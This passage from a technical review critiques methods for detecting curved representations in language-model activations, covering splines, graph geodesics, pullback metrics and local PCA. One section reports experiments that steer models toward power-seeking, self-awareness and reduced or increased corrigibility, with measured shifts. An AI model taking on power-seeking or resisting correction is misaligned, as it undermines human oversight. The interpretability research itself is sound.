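| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The first column tests whether values that are far apart along the activation curve are also far apart in the model's outputs. A distance ratio can't test this, because it uses only the activations. But the correlation along the curve doesn't depend on how the curve bends. Letters spaced evenly along a straight line, an arc or a spiral have the same path lengths up to a constant factor, so they would have the same correlation. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) makes the same point with a flat sheet and a Swiss roll, which is the sheet rolled up.

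High correlations are also easy to obtain when both curves visit many values in the same order, because both distances grow with the number of steps. For example, if one open curve has equal steps and the steps of the other grow steadily until the last is three times the first, the two sets of path lengths still have a correlation of about 0.98. The correlations of 0.999 for letters and ages are higher, but they are largely due to the known order.

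For the weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues also added four points from the fitted splines between every pair of centroids. They excluded pairs of points on the same stretch of a spline, because including them would have inflated the correlation. But only 7 of the 91 points they compared were averages of real activations, so the correlation of 0.99 depends partly on the shape of the splines.

The lower correlations for straight-line distance are indirect evidence of bending, because straight-line distance stops growing in proportion to path length when the path curves. But a simple bend lowers the correlation only slightly: on a perfect circle, straight-line distance and arc length have a correlation of about 0.98. The 0.89 observed for weekdays suggests that their loop is a distorted circle, with uneven spacing or bends out of the plane. The 0.36 for ages could come from a curve that winds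 through many dimensions. However, centroids scattered at random would also give a low correlation for straight-line distance and a high one for distance along a path that joined them in order.

The study's most extreme case was a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The researchers grouped its activations by the car's position and fitted a smoothing spline. Distances along the spline correlated at 0.996 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The spline folded back on itself, so activations for positions far apart in the valley could lie close together.

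To find out whether the rest of the network uses the curve, researchers have to change the activations and observe the outputs. A ratio or a correlation cannot show this, because a model could place its weekday centroids on a ring while its later layers responded only to which centroid was nearest.

### Steering along the curve and across it

Wurgaft and colleagues moved the model's activation from one centroid to another in 50 steps, along either the spline or the straight line, and recorded the output probabilities at each step. Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas along a straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. In the weekday demonstration in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire's own account of the work, the straight path also led the model to predict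 tokens that were not days.

The researchers quantified this by adding up how far the outputs were from the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. They call this sum the energy, and a low energy means that the model's outputs along the path resemble those it produces without intervention. They also ran the test in reverse by starting from a straight line and optimising a path through activation space until its outputs followed the output curve. They then measured how closely that path matched the spline, using R², where 1 is a perfect match.

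| Concept | Energy, spline | Energy, straight line | R² with spline, optimised path | R² with spline, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The energy comparison has a confound. For the straight path, the researchers replaced the whole activation, but for the spline they replaced only the part within 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Part of the spline's advantage could come from leaving more of the prompt intact. This should not affect the weekdays or letters, because they have only 49 and 48 prompts, and 64 components can capture all the differences among so few. It could affect the months, which have 84 prompts, and the ages, which have 909.

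*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) reran the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model, with 21 paraphrases of each weekday question, and kept both paths within the same 64 components. The spline's advantage nearly disappeared. The energies for the spline and the straight line were 0.101 and 0.101 on weekdays, 0.115 and 0.112 on months, 0.023 and 0.026 on letters, and 0.208 and 0.188 on ages.

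This is weaker evidence against the spline than it looks, at least for weekdays. At the end of either path, the target day was the model's top prediction for only 29 per cent of the pairs, with an average probability of 0.05. If an intervention hardly changes the outputs, the energies will be similar whatever the path. The result for months and ages is stronger evidence because the target was always the top prediction at the end of both paths, although its average probability was only 0.13 to 0.14. Oozeer and colleagues themselves identify the missing control, which is to test both kinds of path while replacing the full activation each time.

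They also found that steering along the age spline moved the outputs along a path of length 8.1 in Hellinger distance, although no two distributions can be more than 1 apart. They took this as a sign that a spline through about 91 centroids overshoots. Exact interpolation of many noisy centroids can make a curve zigzag. But the spline also took the model through 95 per cent of the ages between the endpoints, and a path that visits dozens of distinct distributions will be long even without overshooting.

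The reverse test avoids the confound because both the optimised path and the straight line lie within the 64 components. It is better evidence that the bend matters to behaviour, since the optimisation began from a straight line and ended nearer the spline for all four concepts. However, its target outputs included the intermediate values, and a path that has to make the model answer "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday" will probably pass near the centroids for those days. The energy comparison has the same limitation, because the spline passes through those centroids and the straight line does not. Steering along straight segments between neighbouring centroids would show whether the smooth curve between the days has any further effect.

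### Cosine similarity as a guide to distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues offer a theory of why path lengths in activation space might match distances between concept values. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They first assume that each value z maps to one unit vector φ(z), and that this mapping is continuous and one-to-one. Values on a line are then represented by a curve without breaks or crossings, and values on a cycle by a closed loop.

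The second assumption concerns cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For values that are close together, it should depend only on how far apart they are:

cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small step, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the straight-line distance between the two vectors is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. A path is a chain of small steps, and adding them up gives the theorem:

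path length in activation space = √(−2g′(0)) × path length in the concept.

For a weekday circle centred on the origin, the cosine similarity of two times d days apart is cos(2πd/7), which is about 1 − (2π/7)²d²/2 for small d. This approximation gives a distance along the circle of 2π/7 per day, in units of the radius. The arc from Monday to Thursday is three times that, or 2.69, while the chord is 1.95. Cosine similarity gives the distance along the curve for nearby values, and longer distances have to be calculated by adding up short steps.

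The theorem requires a continuous path, so it applies to the seven weekdays only if the model also represents times in between. The function g must also be the same all along the curve. For this to hold exactly, the curvature must be constant, because the second term in the expansion of chord length depends on it. The theorem needs only the first term, so moderate changes in curvature should have little effect, but changes in spacing would make it invalid.

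Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours and calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They also tested it on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, extracting the year representations with a sparse autoencoder, which splits each activation into a few directions from a large set. For each concept, they plotted cosine similarity against squared concept distance, then compared concept distance with estimated path length. They estimated the paths by linking nearby points instead of using the known order, and warn that such links can create false shortcuts.

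The years appeared along the curve in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the path length between two years was not proportional to the number of years between them. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, gave a correlation of 0.99 between concept distance and path length. The formula implies that a year at the end of the century takes up about six times as much of the curve as a year at the beginning.

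The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one failed. Some scale will always fit values in a line, because one can define the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them. How convincing the result is therefore depends on how simple the formula is. Trying the formula on another model with a different release date would be a good test.

Calendar dates matched a yearly cycle, with a correlation of 0.97 between concept distance and path length. The evidence for colours arranged by hue was weaker. In both cases, the match required projecting the embeddings onto their first few principal components. Modell and colleagues doubted that the discarded components were mostly noise, because many had clear structure. They suspected that the model represents distances between dates or colours in a richer way than a simple cycle.

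## Estimating geodesic distance when the values have no known order

Unlike the days of the week, the values of concepts such as power-seeking or persona have no known order. A researcher can collect thousands of activations from prompts in which a model accepts or declines power, but must estimate the paths between them from their positions alone. Researchers either link each point to its nearest neighbours and follow the links, or train a network to fit a smooth surface to the points and measure paths on that surface. Both methods can give a distance ratio well above 1 even when the cloud of points is flat.

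### Paths through a nearest-neighbour graph

Joshua Tenenbaum, Vin de Silva and John Langford published the first method in 2000 under the name Isomap. A researcher can use its graph to estimate the distance ratio as follows:

1. Compute the straight-line distance between every two activations.
2. Link each activation to its k nearest neighbours, and give each link its straight-line length.
3. For any two activations, find the chain of links with the smallest total length.
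4. Divide that length by the straight-line distance between the two activations.

Straight links are good enough between close neighbours because a smooth manifold is nearly flat over a short distance. The table shows the method applied to the seven weekdays on the unit circle.

| k | 1 day apart | 2 days apart | 3 days apart | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.34 | 1.15 |
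| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With k = 2, the graph recovers the calendar ring without any information about the order of the days, and it gives the same ratios as joining neighbouring days with straight segments. With k = 6, the graph links every day to every other day, so the ratio is 1 whatever the shape.

### Shortcuts and detours

A large k creates shortcuts in the graph. For example, points every 5 degrees along 300 degrees of the unit circle leave a gap of 60 degrees between the two ends. The path along the arc from one end to the other is about five times as long as the straight line across the gap. At k = 11 the graph still follows the arc, but by k = 13 the neighbours of each end point include the other end, and the ratio of path length to straight-line distance for that pair drops to 1. A single stray activation in the gap could have a similar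 effect at a smaller k.

A small k can make the estimated distances too long. On a flat square grid with k = 4, each point links only to the points directly beside, above and below it, so the shortest chain between opposite corners is 41 per cent longer than the diagonal, however fine the grid. With k = 8 the graph gains diagonal links, and the largest excess over the straight-line distance falls to 8 per cent.

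Noise also causes detours. Suppose two activations are a distance u apart on a flat surface, and each activation carries independent noise of mean squared length σ², spread over many dimensions. The straight-line distance is then about √(u² + 2σ²), and a chain of m equal steps has length m√((u/m)² + 2σ²). Dividing one by the other gives

ratio ≈ √((u² + 2m²σ²) / (u² + 2σ²)).

Without noise, this ratio is 1. When noise dominates, it approaches m, the number of links in the chain. With σ = 1 and u = 3, the ratio is 1.24 for a chain of two links and 1.57 for a chain of three. A half circle also has a ratio of 1.57, even though the surface here is flat.

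Raising k reduces the number of links in each path, which reduces detours, but it also makes shortcuts more likely. A researcher should therefore compute the ratio for a range of k values and look for a stretch where it barely changes.

### A ratio that keeps falling

In *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, Zhao (2026) computed the ratio for four values of k. The data were short sentences written to express seven states, from "Collapse" to "Unity", along a hypothetical spectrum of consciousness. Four sentence-embedding models turned each sentence into a vector of length 1. The table shows the average ratios.

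| k | BGE | MPNet | MiniLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.36 | 2.41 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 1.99 |
| 30 | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.82 |

Zhao interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign of non-Euclidean structure. But if the sentences densely covered a smooth surface, the ratio should level off as k increases. In BGE it fell by 16 per cent between k = 10 and k = 20, and by another 8 per cent between k = 20 and k = 30.

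The agreement between models also suggests that the ratio does not come from curvature. At any given k, the four averages differ by at most 2.4 per cent, although some models represent the spectrum better than others. A linear probe for a sentence's position on the spectrum explained 78 per cent of the variance in BGE and 64 per cent in MiniLM. The shared ratio more likely comes from the sentences and the values of k, which are the same for every model.

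The number of links in each chain could explain both patterns. In a high-dimensional cloud whose points are all about equally far apart, the ratio is roughly the number of links, and a larger k means fewer links. The medians fit this explanation. In BGE, the median fell from 2.11 to 1.72 between k = 20 and k = 30, while the mean fell only from 1.97 to 1.82. This would happen if the ratios formed two groups, one for chains of two links and one for chains of three, and most pairs were in the three-link group at k = 20 but in the two-link group at k = 30. The vectors' unit length adds little to the ratio, since the arc between two perpendicular unit vectors is only 1.11 times as long as the chord.

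Zhao also found lower ratios between sentences about the same state than between those about distant states. The number of links could also cause this, because similar sentences are closer together and need fewer links. Comparing pairs with equal straight-line distances would remove that effect. Running the same code on flat artificial data would show how much of the 1.8 is still unexplained.

### Paths on a learned surface

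The second method replaces the graph with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an activation into a few numbers z, its latent coordinates, and the decoder f turns z back into an activation. As z varies, f(z) traces a surface in activation space, and training moves this surface closer to the data.

A small step δ in latent coordinates moves the decoded point by about J(z)δ, where J(z) is the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives at z. The squared length of that movement is δᵀg(z)δ, with

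g(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z).

This g is the pullback metric. It converts latent steps into distances in activation space, so a path γ(t) through the latent coordinates, with t running from 0 to 1, has length

L = ∫ √(γ′(t)ᵀ g(γ(t)) γ′(t)) dt.

To find the shortest path, researchers usually minimise the path's energy instead,

E = ∫ γ′(t)ᵀ g(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt.

A path's squared length, L², is never more than its energy, E, and the two are equal when the path runs at constant speed. The path with the least energy is therefore also a shortest path, with its points evenly spaced. To find it, the researcher represents the path as a series of points, fixes the two ends, and moves the others by gradient descent. If the optimisation stops too early or converges on a longer path, the estimated distance is too large.

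Path length under the pullback metric does not depend on the units of the latent coordinate, as the weekday circle shows. Let the decoder be f(z) = (cos z, sin z), with z in radians. Then g = 1, and the path from Monday to Thursday has length 6π/7 ≈ 2.69. With z in weeks instead, the decoder becomes f(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz). The latent distance from Monday to Thursday shrinks to 3/7, but g grows to 4π², so the length is still 2.69.

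A pullback metric can also be defined from the model's outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues treated every steering method as a choice of geometry for activation space. A straight line is the shortest path if all directions count equally. Their spline is the shortest path if distances count as longer in regions without natural activations. A third geometry measures each step by how much it changes the outputs. Oozeer and colleagues approximated this third geometry by training an encoder φ so that distances between encoded activations matched Hellinger distances between the model's predictions. They needed a list of possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but not the order of the answers or a label for each prompt.

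Here the Jacobian belongs to the encoder, which maps thousands of dimensions to a few. JᵀJ alone would assign zero length to movement in most directions, so Oozeer and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix, εI, to give every movement a nonzero length. On the weekday, month, letter and age tasks, their paths ended with 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability on the target answer as the better of the straight line and the spline. Outputs along their paths were closer to natural ones for weekdays and months, but further from them for letters and ages. Their paths used all 4,096 dimensions, whereas the straight line and the spline stayed within 64 principal components. Encoders restricted to those components did not reproduce the gains, so part of the advantage may come from changing more of the activation.

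### The distance ratio in Curveball Steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used decoders in *Curveball Steering* to test whether activation space is flat for four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). They generated thousands of contrasting examples. In one, a model can accept or decline access to users' chat histories, and accepting counts as power-seeking. For each concept, they trained an ensemble of variational autoencoders, which keep the latent coordinates close to a standard normal distribution. They then averaged the decoders' pullback metrics and computed the ratio for 500 random pairs of activations.

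They plotted the four distributions of ratios without giving averages. They report that many ratios are far above 1 and that the distributions differ between concepts, and they conclude that the activation spaces are not flat.

The ratio cannot support this conclusion, because its two distances are in different units. The numerator is a path length in activation space, but the denominator is the latent distance ‖z₁ − z₂‖. For a flat decoder f(z) = sAz + b, where the columns of A are perpendicular and have length 1, J = sA and g = s²I. The shortest path therefore has length s‖z₁ − z₂‖, and the ratio is s for every pair. On the weekday circle, the same formula gives 1 if z is in radians and 2π ≈ 6.28 if z is in weeks, whereas the distance ratio from Monday to Thursday is 1.38.

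A variational autoencoder keeps the spread of z near 1 whatever the scale of the activations, so multiplying every activation by ten would multiply the ratio by about ten. Differences in the ratio between concepts could therefore just mean that some concepts' activations are more spread out. Variation in the ratio within a concept isn't evidence of curvature either, because a flat decoder that stretches one latent coordinate by 2 and another by 6 gives ratios anywhere from 2 to 6, depending on the direction between the two points.

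Dividing by ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, the straight-line distance between the decoded points, would fix the ratio. A flat decoder then gives exactly 1, and the circle gives 1.38 in either unit. For an ensemble with an averaged metric, the matching denominator is the root-mean-square of this distance over the decoders. Dividing by the distance between the original activations could give a ratio below 1, because that distance includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

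Averaging the metrics raises a separate problem, because the autoencoders described in the appendix are trained from different random starting points and each has its own encoder. Two encoders can map different activations to the same z, so averaging the metrics at z would mix different places on the surface. Using one encoder for all the networks would prevent this.

### Steering with curved paths

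The steering experiments in Raval and colleagues use kernel PCA instead of this ratio. Here, kernel PCA amounts to running PCA on the activation coordinates together with products of two or three of them. A straight step in this larger space corresponds to a curved movement of the activation. The method projects an activation into the larger space and moves it in the direction from one class average to the other. It then approximately maps the result back and restores the part of the activation that the projection lost.

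The first test compared linear and curved steering on artificial data, with two classes of points on patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ, mapped into 512 dimensions. κ ranged from 0.1 to 20, giving radii from 100 to 0.5. Below κ = 2, the two methods performed about equally. Above κ = 10, points steered along curves ended a third as far from the training data as points steered linearly.

The curvature is known here by construction, but the comparison favours the curved method. That method maps points back by taking weighted averages of training points, so the results stay near the data however strong the steering is. The linear method has no such limit, and at a strength of 20 it moves a point by 20 units, which is forty times the radius of the smallest sphere if the mapping preserves lengths. The same strength also corresponds to a different step size in the kernel space.

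The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For the four behaviours, the table shows the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer. For the four tones, it shows the increase in a score out of 100 assigned by another language model.

| Concept | Llama, curved | Llama, linear | Phi, curved | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
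| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

Curved steering did better than linear steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons and worse in five, with one tie. It did better in seven of the eight comparisons on behaviours, some by a wide margin, but much worse on humour and rudeness in Llama. The abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is too strong.

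Better steering would not by itself show that a representation is curved, because the kernel method could also do better by having more settings to tune than a single direction, or by adapting the step size to each activation. Raval and colleagues also clustered the activations without the target behaviour and found that the best steering direction differed between clusters. A curved surface would produce this result, but so could noise in a flat cloud, because clustering groups activations that deviate in the same direction, and the vector from each cluster to its paired examples has to undo that shared deviation.

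### Rescaling and graph effects in PersonaManifold

In *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026), the points are personas that a model adopts on instruction, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician. The researchers collected about 2,000 descriptions, a quarter of them of literary characters, and asked each persona 40 questions in versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged each persona's activations and subtracted the activations of the model without a persona.

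Their distance uses a nearest-neighbour graph with locally rescaled link lengths. Around each persona, they find the main directions in which its neighbours vary, and divide a step along each direction by roughly the neighbours' standard deviation there. A step of a given size therefore counts as longer in directions where the neighbours vary less.

To test the distance, Xu and colleagues measured how similarly the personas answered 150 other questions about everyday situations. They formed 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor persona, one that behaved similarly to it and one that behaved differently, and counted how often each distance placed the similar persona closer to the anchor, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

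| Distance | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| Rescaling without graph | 64.3 | 63.9 | 63.0 |
| Graph without rescaling | 65.8 | 65.1 | 64.3 |
| Graph with local rescaling | 68.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |

The researchers credit the graph with 1 to 1.5 points, the difference between the second and third rows, but the third row also drops the rescaling. Compared with the first row, the graph adds 3.5 to 3.7 points and rescaling adds 2.2 to 2.4, and using both adds about the sum of the two. The size of the graph's effect is uncertain, though, because a separate test that appears to use the same unscaled graph scored only 63.8, 63.1 and 62.0, which would reduce the graph's gain to 1.2 to 1.7 points.

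Xu and colleagues attribute the graph's contribution to curvature. But graph paths also follow dense regions and avoid gaps between clusters, which could help predict behaviour even if all the personas lay in a flat subspace.

The paper also gives distance ratios for 50,000 random pairs of personas. The most common values were 1.15 to 1.25, and about 60 per cent of pairs were above 1.2. These ratios have a units problem like the one in *Curveball Steering*. The path length is in rescaled units, but Xu and colleagues do not describe rescaling the straight-line distance to match. Multiplying every activation by ten would barely change the path length but would make the straight line ten times longer, so the ratio would fall to about a tenth. A ratio of 1.2 therefore does not mean that the path is 20 per cent longer than the straight line. Measuring the graph path in ordinary Euclidean units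 would fix this.

The triplet scores avoid the problem because they compare distances of the same kind. However, the researchers also split the pairs into quarters by ratio. In Llama, their distance scored 1.4 points higher than straight-line distance in the lowest quarter and 11.7 points higher in the highest. They interpret a high ratio as strong bending, but two personas separated in a direction of rare variation would also have a high ratio, even on a flat surface.

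The same ambiguity affects their steering results. For pairs with high ratios in Llama, they steered the model partway between the two personas and scored how consistent its answers were. Steering along the smoothed graph path scored 0.72, against 0.58 for the straight line, and people rated its dialogues as more natural. Halfway from the paediatrician to a combative trial lawyer, the straight path produced an answer that both welcomed and rejected criticism, while the graph path produced a measured professional reply. Staying near observed personas seems to help, but it could help whether the personas lie on a curved surface or in separate flat clusters.

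Xu and colleagues checked their distance estimates on artificial surfaces with known geodesics. With 5,000 points, the rank correlation between estimated and true distances was 0.92 on a sphere and 0.94 on a Swiss roll. It fell to 0.86 when they placed the roll in ten dimensions. Rank correlations cannot validate a ratio, because they stay the same if every estimate is too long by the same factor. The artificial surfaces were also sampled far more densely than the personas, whose intrinsic dimension Xu and colleagues estimated at 15 to 23. A grid of 5,000 points on a two-dimensional surface has about 71 points in each direction, while a grid of 2,000 points in 20 dimensions has about 1.5.

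## Comparing local with global principal components

A bent curve looks nearly straight through a small enough window, while a straight line looks straight through any window. Researchers can therefore look for bending without measuring any paths. They fit one flat subspace to the whole set of activations, fit others to small neighbourhoods within it, and compare how much variance the fits leave unexplained. The procedure is:

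1. Run PCA on all the points and record the share of their variance that the first d components leave unexplained, for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Pick a point, collect its neighbours (the k nearest, or all those within a fixed radius) and run PCA on them alone. Record the share of the neighbourhood's own variance that d components leave unexplained.
3. Repeat this for many points, and compare the local and global shares at the same d.
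4. Treat the first d local components at each point as an estimate of the tangent space there, and measure the angles between the tangent spaces of nearby points.

Two d-dimensional subspaces have d principal angles between them, which generalize the single angle between two lines. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of V do the same for the other, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

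On the weekday circle, one principal component fitted to all seven days leaves 50 per cent of the variance unexplained, while one fitted to Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday leaves 7 per cent. This local component is parallel to the tangent at Tuesday and makes an angle of 51.4 degrees with the component fitted to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. If the days lay on a straight line, both unexplained shares and the angle would be zero. A local unexplained share far below the global one is a sign of bending, though separate flat clusters pointing in different directions would also produce it.

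### The variance a bend leaves unexplained

Near any point on a smooth curve, let x be the position along the tangent. The curve then leaves the tangent by a height of about κx²/2, where κ is its curvature. Suppose the points are evenly spread from x = −a to x = a. Their variance along the tangent is a²/3, and the variance of their heights is

(κ²/4)(a⁴/5 − a⁴/9) = κ²a⁴/45.

Dividing the second by the first gives

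variance off the tangent / variance along it ≈ κ²a²/15.

In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011) derived a more general formula, for manifolds of any dimension, that gives the same ratio. The table compares this ratio with exact values for arcs of the unit circle, both as shares of the total variance.

| Arc | Half-length a | Off the tangent, exact | Off the tangent, from the formula |
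|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth of a turn | 0.39 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Quarter turn | 0.79 | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Half turn | 1.57 | 16% | 14% |
| Whole circle | 3.14 | 50% | 40% |

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the first principal component of three consecutive days leaves 7 per cent of their variance unexplained. A continuous arc of the same length would leave only 5 per cent. The figure for the three days is higher because two of the three points are at the ends of the arc. For five consecutive days, 28 per cent is unexplained.

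When a manifold has more dimensions, the same curvature leaves a much smaller share of the variance outside the tangent space. For a d-dimensional piece of a sphere, the ratio of variance outside the tangent space to variance within it is κ²r²/((d + 2)(d + 4)), where κ is the curvature and r is the radius of the neighbourhood. The divisor is 15 for a curve and 528 for a 20-dimensional surface. A small residual is therefore weaker evidence of flatness when the manifold has many dimensions.

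### Reporting the size of the flat region

Halving the window cuts the share of variance that a flat fit leaves unexplained to about a quarter of its previous value. On any smooth manifold, a researcher with enough points and little noise can push this share below any threshold by shrinking the window, so calling a representation "locally linear" is uninformative without a scale. A useful measure of that scale is the size of the largest window in which a flat fit leaves less than a stated share of the variance unexplained.

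If one principal component may leave at most a small fraction ε of the variance unexplained, the longest window it can fit on a curve of curvature κ has a half-length of about √(15ε)/κ. On a weekday circle of radius 1, a threshold of 5 per cent allows an arc of length 1.74, or 28 per cent of the ring. A threshold of 1 per cent allows only 0.77, which is less than the distance between neighbouring days. Testing for flatness takes at least three points, so the seven weekday centroids are too far apart to test it at 1 per cent. Twelve months on the same circle allow a slightly finer test, since three consecutive months leave 2.3 per cent of the variance unexplained and four leave 5.6 per cent.

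Lengths depend on the scale of the activations, so the window is best given as a fraction of the whole curve or of the data's spread. The number of neighbours is a poor substitute because the same k covers a smaller window where points are denser. Bernas and colleagues argue that this hides curvature around common words. In the decoder models they tested, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position during training than those of rare tokens. As samples crowd around a centre, variance along the tangent shrinks with the square of their distance from the centre, while variance off the tangent shrinks with the fourth power.

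### Curvature from tangent angles and quadratic fits

The angle between two nearby tangents, divided by the distance between the points where they touch the curve, estimates its curvature. For neighbouring weekdays, the estimate is 1 using the distance along the arc and 1.03 using the straight-line distance.

The two points must be close together. A line has no forward direction, so the angle between two lines is never more than 90 degrees and understates any larger turn. On the weekday circle, the tangent turns by 103 degrees over two days, but the angle between the two tangent lines is 77 degrees. Over three days the tangent turns by 154 degrees, and the angle between the lines drops to 26 degrees.

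The alternative is to fit a parabola. After local PCA, the researcher regresses each coordinate perpendicular to the tangent space on the squares and products of the tangent coordinates. Bernas and colleagues state the relation behind this fit as

n ≈ ½ II(v, v),

where v is the displacement along the tangent space, n is the offset perpendicular to it, and II is the second fundamental form, which collects the curvatures in all directions. For a curve, the offset is κv²/2, so doubling the fitted coefficient gives κ.

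A wide window biases this estimate upward, because a circle curves away from its tangent faster than a parabola does. Relative to Tuesday, Monday and Wednesday lie 0.782 along the tangent and 0.377 away from it, which gives a curvature of 1.23 instead of the true value of 1. With three neighbouring months, the estimate is 1.07. The fit also needs many points when the manifold has many dimensions. A 20-dimensional surface has 210 quadratic coefficients for each perpendicular direction.

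### Noise and the choice of neighbourhood

Small windows reduce the bias from bending but magnify noise. Suppose each activation has scatter of mean squared length σ², spread over many dimensions. For a curve, the ratio of unexplained to explained variance is then about

κ²a²/15 + 3σ²/a².

As the window widens, the noise term falls and the curvature term rises. The ratio is the sum of these two terms, and it is smallest at a ≈ 2.6√(σ/κ), where it equals 0.89κσ. On the weekday circle with σ = 0.05, the ratio is at least 4.5 per cent for any window.

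Plotting the ratio for a range of window sizes can separate noise from curvature, which a single window size cannot do. The residual is mostly noise if doubling the window cuts the ratio to a quarter, and mostly curvature if doubling the window quadruples the ratio.

Noise also creates false curvature. On a straight line with n points in a window of half-length a, a quadratic fit gives a typical false curvature of 6.7σ/(a²√n). Splitting the window in two and comparing the tangents of the halves gives almost the same error, 6.9σ/(a²√n). With σ = 1 and 100 single activations in a window as long as a quarter turn of the weekday circle, both errors are about 1.1, so the straight line would look about as curved as the circle.

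Kaslovsky and Meyer analyse the same trade-off for estimating the direction of the tangent space and recommend choosing the neighbourhood that minimises a bound on the error. They also show that no neighbourhood gives a reliable tangent if curvature and noise are both large. For a curve in 4,096 dimensions, their condition requires the curvature times the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate to be below about 0.14.

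*Tangent space estimation for smooth embeddings of Riemannian manifolds* (2012) also concludes that the neighbourhood's size should be inversely proportional to the curvature. It adds that noise of equal size in every direction should not bias the tangent estimate, but structured noise may. In language models, other concepts are a likely source of structured noise. For example, a month circle of radius 1 in a separate plane has a variance of 0.5 along each axis, while a quarter turn of the weekday circle has a variance of only 0.18 along its tangent. The first principal component of activations with similar weekdays but mixed months would therefore be a month direction.

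### Collapsed features in a robot controller

The clearest comparison at equal dimension comes from networks that control simulated robots. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate expert controllers and studied the activations just before the output layer. With enough weight decay, a penalty on large weights, these activations collapse into a flat subspace with about as many dimensions as the network has outputs.

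The network for Halfcheetah, a running robot, has six outputs, and its collapsed activations had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 3.6. PCA on all the activations was compared with PCA on each activation's 64 nearest neighbours.

| Components | Global error | Local error | Global / local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0034 | 0.000028 | 121 |
| 5 | 0.0075 | 0.000079 | 95 |
| 4 | 0.084 | 0.00035 | 240 |
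| 3 | 0.49 | 0.0015 | 327 |

The difference is largest in the last row, where three components leave an error of 0.49 when fitted to the whole set and 0.0015 when fitted to neighbourhoods.

The share of this gap due to bending depends on whether the researchers divided each local error by the variance of its own neighbourhood, which they do not specify. Without that division, local errors would be smaller even in a flat cloud, because neighbourhoods are small. With 20,000 points spread evenly over 3.6 dimensions, a neighbourhood of 64 points extends about a fifth as far as the whole set, which would lower the error by a factor of about 24. The observed factors are 95 to 327, so neighbourhood size is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

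Andriopoulos and colleagues infer a nearly four-dimensional manifold inside a five-dimensional flat subspace. They cite a jump in global error when going from five components to four, and a jump in local error when going from four to three. The global error does grow elevenfold from five components to four. But the local error grows by a factor of 4.4 from five to four and 4.3 from four to three, so it is not specific evidence for four dimensions. The evidence for curvature is more direct in two simpler tasks, where the collapsed activations had an intrinsic dimension of one and formed visibly bent curves in plots of their principal components.

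### Residuals of 10⁻⁵ in small language models

Mabrok applied local PCA to six language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The analysis used about 1,800 activations per layer, taken at every token of passages from Wikipedia. The share of variance outside the local principal subspace was around 10⁻⁵ at every layer, which Mabrok took as support for a smooth manifold with low curvature.

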